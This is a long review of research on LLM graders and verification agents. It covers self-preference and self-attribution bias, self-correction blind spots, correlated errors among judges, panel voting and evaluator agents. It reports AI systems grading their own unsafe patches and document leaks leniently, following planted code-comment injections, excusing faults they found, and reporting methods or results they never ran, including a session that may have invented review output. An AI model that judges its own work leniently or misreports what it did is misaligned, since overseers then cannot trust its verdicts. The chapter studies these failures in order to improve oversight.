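Not every model favours its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, meaning that their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The researchers recorded how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs in which both answers came from other models.

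Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences, such as for length or style, but it can't. It counts every pair of other models' answers once from each side, so each pair contributes one success and one failure whichever answer the grader prefers. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the grader keeps its choice when the order changes. If a grader prefers long answers but writes short ones, this method will make it appear to underrate itself. This is a realistic concern because, in the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.3 places higher.

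*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of underrating. It compares each grader's rating of its own answers with other graders' ratings of the same answers. On the paper's own data, self-ratings ranged from 21% below the others' average to 56% above it. On another benchmark, GPT-4o rated itself 38% below the average. The ratings come from choices between pairs of answers, so general harshness in grading can't explain GPT-4o's low self-rating. The percentages themselves mean little, because the ratings use the Elo system from chess, which has no natural zero.

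Harsh marking does affect scores. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher, probably because it gives every model low scores. Terra might well be strict with its own work when grading against a fixed pass mark, but it would favor its own answers when ranking models against each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked its own answers 1.2 places higher than the other graders did and scored them 0.67 points higher, so it would be a risky choice for either kind of grading.

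### The same work in the model's own turn

Self-preference experiments compare different graders or different pieces of work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues kept both fixed and changed how the conversation presented the work. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, in three formats:

- In the baseline, a new conversation begins and the work appears in a user's message.
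- In the previous-turn format, the work appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it within a single response.

In one experiment, models wrote patches, or small software fixes, for problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects. They rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the projects' own tests then showed which ones worked.

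The researchers summarised the ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.5. Unlike TPR and TNR, AUROC does not depend on where the developer sets the pass mark.

| How the grader saw its own patches | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
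|---|---|---|
| In a user's message | 0.99 | 1% |
| In its own previous turn | 0.92 | 8% |
| In the same turn | 0.89 | 11% |

When patches appeared as the model's own work, ratings of bad patches rose more than ratings of good ones, so the two groups' ratings overlapped more. The figures come from a single model, which the paper identifies as GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another.

The grader separated its good and bad patches almost perfectly in the baseline, where they came in a user's message. This rules out the idea that it couldn't detect its own mistakes. All three formats contained the information needed for a correct verdict, but the grader used that information less well when the work appeared as its own.

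In another experiment, researchers planted fake maintainers' notes in the code comments of software projects. The notes contained instructions to write unsafe code, such as a database query that an attacker could exploit. The researchers kept the patches in which a model had followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared as its own work.

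Some individual ratings changed even more. In a simulated office where Claude Opus 4 could leak confidential documents by email, it sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

Telling the grader that it had written the work had little effect on its ratings. When the researchers left a patch in the user's message and changed only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the conversation's structure implied that the model had written the patch.

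Chae and colleagues, however, found that labels affected scores. In a second experiment with the story selections, they described the same selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. All ten graders gave higher scores under the first label, regardless of who had made the selection, by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. Six graders both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

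The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the overall score moved by only 0.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale. An effect that small could easily have gone unnoticed in the patch ratings. Labels also probably affect judgments of taste, such as whether a story idea is original, more than judgments of whether a patch creates a security hole.

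More reasoning does not reliably reduce a grader's bias toward its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and found no consistent change in the bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by contrast, found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a grader work out which of two conflicting answers is right, but helps less when the grader can already recognise the fault and the conversation leads it to discount that fault. The evidence for the second part of this explanation comes from one model in one setting.

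The cause of self-attribution bias is unknown. The researchers compare it with people's tendency to defend decisions they have made, and suggest that training a model to behave as a consistent agent may distort its later judgement. They didn't test either idea. Their tasks were short, so the size of the effect in a job lasting hundreds of steps is uncertain.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

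Testing a grader on a fixed set of examples can hide self-attribution bias almost completely. Developers usually test this way, with good and bad examples written by people or other models, because they can label the examples once and reuse them for every new grader.

When the researchers put another model's patches into the grader's own turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99. It fell to 0.89 and 0.92 only when the grader had written the patches itself. Across grader-producer pairs, the inflation was largest when both were the same model. The format alone did not cause the drop, so the grader must have responded to something in the work that marked it as its own.

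Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to review its own patches at the end of each job. The developer tests the review prompt on 500 labelled patches from other sources. The ratings separate good patches from bad almost perfectly, so the developer sets a pass mark that catches nearly all the bad ones. In use, the agent reviews patches it has just written, and it rates the bad ones higher than it rated bad patches in the test. Some of them pass, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed.

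The rule has exceptions. In 200 computer-use scenarios that the researchers wrote in advance, many involving scam emails, some models still rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own. On essays written by others, the average rating moved in the grader's favour for only three of the ten models and against it for the other seven. A fixed test set might therefore show a small bias, no bias or a bias in the wrong direction. To measure the real bias, a developer has to let the grader produce the work, then obtain correct labels for it and compare ratings in the format the agent uses with ratings of the same work in a fresh session.

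### Mistakes a model corrects only for others

An agent can also catch a mistake while it is still working. Despite high early hopes for this kind of self-correction, Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes this work and a later survey, which found no successful self-correction using only a model's own prompted feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it.

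Some later results agree. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, solutions were reviewed by the same five models that wrote them, none of which reason at length before answering. The models made 342 answers worse and 233 better, which lowered their accuracy by 2.1%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions because more of the original answers were already right.

These results don't show whether the models were unable to find their mistakes or merely failed to look for them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error in different turns. In one condition, a user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the question came from the user but the wrong answer was already in the model's own response, and the model continued from there. A model that corrected the error in the first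 condition must have had the necessary knowledge. Tsui defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's response ÷ accuracy after the error in the user's message)

The test included 286 trivial questions and 1,761 mathematics problems with errors in their worked solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered the trivial questions 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the error was its own, a blind spot of 57%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

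This doesn't mean that models miss 64.5% of their own mistakes, because the errors were artificial and, as Tsui points out, the size of the blind spot depends on the experiment's design. When three small models were shown real mathematical errors of their own in a user's message, they corrected between 6.1% and 9.9% of them, so they were able to fix at least that share. The rest may have been beyond their ability, in which case changing the format would not help.

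Besides authorship, the two conditions differ in whether the model is expected to reply. When the error is in a user's message, the model is expected to respond, and pointing out the error is an obvious way to do so. When the error is in the model's own response, the answer may look complete, so the model naturally stops. Tsui could not vary authorship and the expectation of a reply separately. The blind spot is therefore a failure to correct without a prompt, whereas in the previous-turn format of *Self-Attribution Bias* the user explicitly asks for a rating and the grader is still too generous.

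### "Wait" and the training data

When Tsui inserted "Wait" after the error in the model's response, the blind spot shrank by an average of 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently make many of these corrections but seldom started them on their own.

The proposed explanation is that models' training data rarely contains corrections. In five common collections of training examples for chat models, the typical response contained none of the words that usually introduce a correction. In two large collections produced by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. The chat collections contain so few corrections because people who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones.

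Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the model's blind spot fell by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, but the improvement carried over to mathematical problems, so the model had apparently learned a habit of checking and not just new facts.

Turn labels also contribute. In two small models, Tsui compared the internal activity when the same error appeared in the user's turn and in the model's turn, and calculated the average difference. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. Inserting "Wait" also led to corrections but hardly moved the activity in this direction, so at least two mechanisms seem to be involved.

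### Whether reasoning models still do it

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and their training rewards them for recovering from mistakes along the way. Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own response. Qwen3-32B recovered from its own errors 4.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 89.4% of the time with it. Inserting "Wait" with extended reasoning off raised the rate from 4.5% to 79.3%.

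There are exceptions. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions but almost none on the hardest set. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested whether models catch more errors in their own reasoning when the faulty step is relabelled so that it no longer appears as theirs. Relabelling made no difference to gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that already flagged 76.7% of the errors. Qwen3-30B, also in its reasoning mode, started at 53.3% and gained 30 percentage points.

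A model can reach the correct final answer without openly correcting an error in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in the reasoning of models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. In 55–78% of cases on one set of school mathematics problems, the models reached the right answer but left the mistake uncorrected in their written reasoning. They corrected it explicitly in fewer than 6%. Tsui's method counts all of these as successes because it checks only the final answer.

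Recovering from a planted error is also easier than judging one's own reasoning. When QwQ-32B's own solution to one of Tsui's mathematics problems contained a planted error, the model's next word was "Wait" more than 70% of the time. But in *RiddleBench* (2025), a collection of logic puzzles, the same model flagged only 17.3% of its own flawed reasoning, compared with 44.1% of another model's. The two sets of mistakes were different, so QwQ's own may simply have been harder for it to find. A planted error is usually one the model would not have made, whereas its real errors come from gaps in ability that also limit its checking.

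## What changes when a fresh session, another model or a panel does the grading

A model can overlook a mistake in its own work because the conversation shows that the work is its own, or because the model lacks the knowledge needed to avoid the mistake. A fresh session without the producer's conversation removes only the first cause. A different model may have the missing knowledge, and a panel of models may have more of it between them, unless they all make the same mistakes, as they often do.

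### The same model in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review*, published in March 2026 and later revised, measured what a fresh session adds when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. In separate sessions it planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all. One made a calendar function count Saturdays as working days. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions, three times for each piece:

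- one review in the conversation that produced the work
- a second review in that conversation, with the first one visible
- a review in a fresh session that contained the work and the original request
- a review in a fresh session that contained only the work

A program matched the reported errors to the planted ones. Precision is the share of reported errors that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. Recall plays the same part as the TNR, except that it counts single errors instead of whole pieces of work. The F1 score combines the two:

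F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(The study calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column differs slightly from what the formula gives for the other two.)

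Only the fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same conversation was statistically significant. Its 1.5-point lead over a single self-review could easily be due to chance, and the self-review found slightly more of the planted errors.

The first version of the paper claimed more because it tested only the first of the three runs. In that run, the fresh session scored 37.2% and the single self-review scored 25.7%. In the second run, the self-review scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%.

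The author excluded the third self-review run because there was no way to confirm that its findings were a reviewer's unaltered output. A Claude session had copied all the same-model reviews into structured files, and no raw output survived. In the third run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results. The session may have pasted genuine findings into the script, or it may have edited or invented them. The excluded run had the lowest self-review score, 19.4%, and including it would have made the fresh session's lead over a single self-review statistically significant. The author describes the remaining runs as unverified too.

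Even the surviving result is unreliable. The fresh session beat the second review by 18.5 points in the first run and 2.5 in the second, and they tied in the third. The fresh-session reviews were also largely in English and the second reviews in Korean, while the matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions, so the difference in language may also have affected the scores.

This is a much smaller benefit than *Self-Attribution Bias* would suggest, since its grader separated good patches from bad almost perfectly once they appeared in a user's message. Two differences between the tasks might explain the gap. First, a model that has to list errors will look for some, whereas a model that gives a rating can just rate too high. Second, the errors were planted deliberately, not made by the model while it was trying to get the work right. The bias on patches almost disappeared when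 the grader had not written them itself, so an experiment with planted errors may understate how much a fresh session helps with real ones.

Leaving out the original request seemed to help Claude, but this difference also fell short of significance. Omitting the request has a serious drawback, because a grader that hasn't seen it can't detect when well-made work does the wrong thing.

### A different model

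Song later gave the 30 pieces to models from other companies (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026). GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of about 32%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27–29% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 24–27%. None was significantly better than Claude in a fresh session.

The two models found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude's fresh-session review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). But on the 29 pieces that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a gap that could be chance. Much of the benefit of adding GPT-5.4 to Claude may therefore come from its being a better reviewer, rather than a different model. The 56.7% was also the best result for a mixed pair, and other runs went as low as 44.7%.

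A different model raises its own false alarms. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the reports that matched no planted error came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer said that a feature or tool in the work did not exist. An older grader will probably make this mistake often when a newer model's work mentions something released after the grader's training.

In programming, which model reviews which can matter more than the difference between them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 medium and hard contest problems, then review each other's programs and their own. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and returned either the draft or a corrected program. Hidden tests then checked whether the result worked.

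| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it repaired 26 and broke 5. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's drafts and broke 13, about one in eight of those that had worked. Rewriting a working program is a damaging false alarm, and a weaker reviewer has many more chances to raise one when most of the drafts already work. GPT-5.5 also gained 13 points by reviewing its own drafts, so a fresh look by the same model can help. But the cheapest good arrangement was Claude without a reviewer, which solved 106 problems at 23 cents each, compared with 104 at 44 cents each for GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer.

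A larger study does point to a benefit from difference as such. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models solve problems and mark solutions, and measured

gain = share of passed answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The gain estimates how much a producer would improve if it kept trying until the grader passed an answer. The grader in the first worked example has a gain of about six points on the harder tasks, because 66% of the work it passes is good, compared with 60% of all the work.

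Models gained least from grading their own answers, somewhat more from grading those of models in the same family, and most from grading those of other families. Graders accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from grading themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from one such family, Qwen3, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

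Part of this pattern may simply reflect differences in the strength of the models being graded. A strong model grading its own answers has only strong work to check, whereas many of the answers it grades from other families come from weaker models. Those models have more room to improve and, as Zhou and colleagues found, make mistakes that are easier to catch.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), which has graders mark each step of solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, shows how easily errors that are hard to find can be mistaken for self-favour. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, which looks like self-favour. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors were apparently hard for both models to find.

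### When the grader makes the producer's mistake

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, and its answer includes this error. A grader that has learned the same error will find nothing wrong. A fresh session of the same model won't help, and neither will an instruction to be strict. A grader from another company will help only if it has learned the correct information.

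*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models, even those from different developers.

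Some of this agreement comes from the test questions or the answer key rather than from a defect the models share. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on an answer that counts as an error. But tempting options mislead graders as well as producers, so a grader may still approve the producer's error.

Kim and colleagues showed that consequence by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. When the grader and producer were both wrong, the grader passed the answer if they had chosen the same option. At the average rate of agreement, that is 60 of every 100 such answers. When only the grader was wrong, it failed a correct answer. Each grader therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. These figures describe a simplified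 case, because a real grader reads the producer's reasoning and may revise its own answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested graders that did read free-text answers. They measured the similarity between models with a variant of Cohen's kappa, designed so that similarity wouldn't rise merely because both models were accurate. It defines chance agreement as the rate at which two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on the right option 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and on a wrong one 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in total. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

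Nine graders then marked 39 models' answers without a key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being graded. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Some leaderboards leave the grader out of the ranking to avoid self-preference, but the grader can still favor models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, which will make independent graders harder to find.

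Graders with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM graders with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The LLM graders cost 16 to 357 times as much and were often no more accurate. On the 84 errors about which Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident, three LLM graders gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have done so about 50% of the time.

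The human labels account for some of this overlap. Of the 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so the graders' answers may have been reasonable. The overlap was smaller but still well above chance across all of Jev's errors. It also limited the gains from a popular way of combining graders, in which a cheap one decides the cases it is sure about and passes the rest to an expensive one. These combinations often halved the cost, but none beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 percentage points when the expensive graders came from their makers' cheaper, faster tiers. The cheap grader doesn't pass on its confident errors, and the expensive one would have got most of those cases wrong anyway.

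*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) likewise found that the same prompts misled decision models and LLM graders. This is less surprising because five of the eight decision models were Qwen language models with further training. Different models also make similar errors outside grading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

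### Majority votes and vetoes

The case for a panel goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than wrong, and the voters err independently, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Lenient graders can violate both conditions.

Most of the 14 graders of student feedback caught less than a quarter of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues combined their verdicts by majority vote, with a comment needing eight votes to pass. The panel caught just 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most graders tended to approve them. A minority veto, which let any four graders reject a comment, caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones.

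It helps to compare these figures with what independent graders would have achieved. Suppose that each of the 14 catches 25% of invalid comments and that their misses are unrelated. The chance that exactly k of them reject a given invalid comment is

C(14, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(14 − k)

where C(14, k) is the number of ways to choose k graders from 14. Adding this up from k = 7, the number of rejections that defeats a majority, gives about 4%. Adding it up from k = 4 gives about 48%. The real majority therefore did much better than independent graders would have, and the real veto did much worse.

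Correlation between graders explains both gaps. Graders tend to catch or miss the same invalid comments, so more of these comments get at least seven rejections, and fewer get at least four, than if the graders voted independently. If all 14 graders always voted alike, either rule would catch 25% of invalid comments. Correlation therefore moves both rules towards 25%, the majority up from 4% and the veto down from 48%.

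The two catch rates, together with the share of invalid comments that got past every grader, give a rough picture of how the votes fell:

| Graders rejecting an invalid comment | Observed | Independent, 25% each | Independent, 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–29% | 2% | 4% |
| 1 to 3 | 40–43% | 50% | 65% |
| 4 to 6 | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| 7 or more | 19% | 4% | 1% |

The last column is included because 25% is a rough figure. Most of the graders caught less than that, and one caught far more. If each grader caught 20%, independence would predict about 30% for the veto, almost exactly what it achieved, so the veto's shortfall depends on the assumed rate. The other signs of correlation remain at either rate. Far more comments got past every grader than independence would predict, and far more drew seven or more rejections. Missing verdicts also make the results slightly less certain. The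 graders returned no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, or 3.5% after the researchers repaired the data, and the majority rule counted a missing vote against the comment.

On the 1,000 outputs of the first worked example, the veto would catch 23 of the 75 bad ones and wrongly reject about 42 good ones. Its Youden's J is 0.26, below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.37, so the 14 graders with a veto were worse at telling good work from bad than the best of them alone. But Gemini raised far more false alarms, so a team that can tolerate only a few might still choose the veto. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes.

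Newer and more accurate graders meet Condorcet's first condition but not the second. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label was the majority view of 100 people. To express how much the models' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation of r,

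effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

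All nine graders agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent graders of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the test deliberately included items on which people disagree. But the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7 on items with a clear human consensus, and was 2.0 on a separate test with definite right answers.

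The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single grader on 71.8%. On the three other tests, the best grader beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The comparison favours the best grader a little, because identifying it requires labelled examples. The nine graders averaged 67.5% on the sentence pairs, so a team without labels that picked one at random would on average have done worse than the panel.

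## Verification agents that report a pass without testing

A verification agent is a grader with tools. Before it gives a verdict, it can run a program, use an application in a browser or query a database. It can therefore check whether a file that another agent claims to have saved exists, which a panel of graders that only read the agent's report can't do. But a verification agent can also report a pass without using its tools, after reading the code and deciding that it looks right.

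### From requirement to verdict

Suppose a coding agent adds a cancellation button to a theatre's ticket website. The button should let customers cancel until the day before the performance, refund them only once, and put the seat back on sale. A verification agent must then read the requirement, choose checks, run them, read the results and give a verdict. It can go wrong at any step.

If a verification agent works from the producer's summary ("added a cancellation button") instead of the requirement, it may never check the deadline or the seat. Long requirements make such gaps likely. In *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job*, Dudek describes a web application with about 7,500 lines of specifications. A coding agent wrote 261 test cases for it and marked the job as done. When Dudek told the agent to compare the tests with the specifications, it found 117 missing scenarios.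 It added those and declared the job done again, but another comparison revealed more gaps.

The easiest check is the ordinary case, in which one customer cancels one ticket a week in advance and the refund arrives. That doesn't show what happens when someone cancels an hour before the performance or presses the button twice. The agent may also run only the tests the producer wrote. If the producer misread the deadline, its program and its tests will probably contain the same mistake, so the tests will pass.

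The agent may read the code and describe what a check would show instead of running it. Reading works well for short programs, and the current models in Farrag's study passed only about 1% of the buggy programs when they judged by reading. But in a larger application, the fault may lie in the connection between two parts that each look correct.

The agent can also misjudge the result of a check it did run. A web server may return a success status code with a page showing that the refund failed, and an agent that looks only at the status code will record a pass. Or the agent may notice that pressing the button twice produces two refunds, decide that few customers will do this, and approve the feature anyway.

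When an agent skips a check, its log contains no command for that check. When it finds a fault but excuses it, the log contradicts its verdict. Testing only the ordinary case is the hardest of these failures to spot, because the log shows real commands with real results.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

The Anthropic engineer who reported in March 2026 that evaluators were too generous was building a system of several agents, described in an account that Anthropic published. The idea for the system came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces data such as images and a second tries to tell it from real examples.

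The engineer first tried it on web page design, with one agent producing pages and another grading them. The grader opened each page in a browser and scored its design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The grader's prompt included examples with detailed scores to bring its judgments closer to the engineer's. Over 5 to 15 rounds the scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

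For complete applications the engineer used three agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5:

- The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
- The generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and reviewed its own work before handing it over.
- The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, with a browser-control tool called Playwright, and checked what the application stored in its database.

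Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and it and the evaluator revised the proposal until they agreed. They therefore set the criteria for a pass before there was any code that the evaluator might excuse. The evaluator then graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A sprint that scored below the minimum for any of these failed and went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

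The engineer asked both a single agent and the full system to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't work. Characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls, because the code that defined them had no working link to the code that ran the game. The full system planned 16 features over ten sprints, and its agents agreed on 27 test criteria for the third sprint alone, which covered the level editor. The engineer could play the resulting game, though one level contained a wall too high to jump. The full system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

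In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. Its tests were also superficial and missed less obvious bugs. The engineer read its logs, picked out verdicts that a person would have decided differently, and changed the prompt to address them. After several rounds, the engineer found the grading reasonable, though the evaluator still missed some bugs, particularly in deeply nested features it hadn't explored.

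The evaluator became less useful when the engineer moved to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The engineer dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished a complete build. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model could manage alone, but it still found gaps in the generator's work on harder ones. In one four-hour run, which cost $124, the generator built a music production program. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

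This is one engineer's experience, not a controlled trial. The comparison of game makers used one run of each system. The full system also had a planner, a longer specification and far more computing time, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the testing. The engineer also doesn't count the faults that the evaluator caught, missed or excused before and after the prompt changes. But the early runs show that a model can have a browser, find a real fault and still approve the work.

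### How often agents find a fault and carry on

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found the same behaviour in agents that do scientific research. They gave 100 tasks based on published papers to eight combinations of model and agent software. In each run, the agent planned, ran experiments, wrote a report and finally reviewed its own report.

In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical problem in its work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent found that its baseline, the result that a new method has to beat, was broken. One line of code would have fixed it, but the agent left it broken and opened its abstract with the resulting false claim. Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in the software required the agent to revise its report in response to the review. A system could reject the report until either the result or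 the claim changed, but they did not test this.

The 82.5% figure itself comes from an LLM grader, an agent that read each run's code, logs and data and labelled the failures. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the agent found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, with a kappa of 0.75. A model that saw only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5%, with a kappa of 0.53. Access to the files probably explains much of the difference, although the agent also followed a stricter procedure. The figure for ignored problems is less certain than these averages suggest, because Fei and colleagues are less confident in the whole group of failures that includes it. Experts find it easier to recognise a report that contradicts a file than to judge how an agent responded to its own criticism.

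Agents also often reported work they hadn't done. In 72.1% of runs the agent described a method that its code didn't follow, and in 60.5% it made a claim that nothing it had run could support. Invented results varied more by model, appearing in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. For most failures, the agent's own files contained evidence against its claim, so comparing the two would have exposed the failure.

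Teams of agents have similar trouble. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified such teams' failures in a scheme called MAST. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST draws on 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks and sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups, including task verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations, puts 23.5% of failures in the task verification group. Missing or incomplete checks make up 8.2% of all failures, and checks that approved wrong output make up 9.1%.

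It also compares how often an incorrect check occurred in failed and successful runs:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* concludes that verification failures strongly predict task failure. Part of that link is automatic, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has almost by definition checked it incorrectly. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained an incorrect check, so success at the task doesn't show that the verification worked.

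A separate workspace for each agent doesn't remove these failures. MAST is based on teams that shared a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in teams whose agents keep their information private. It lists "no re-check" and "detection without consequence" among the failures common to both kinds of team.

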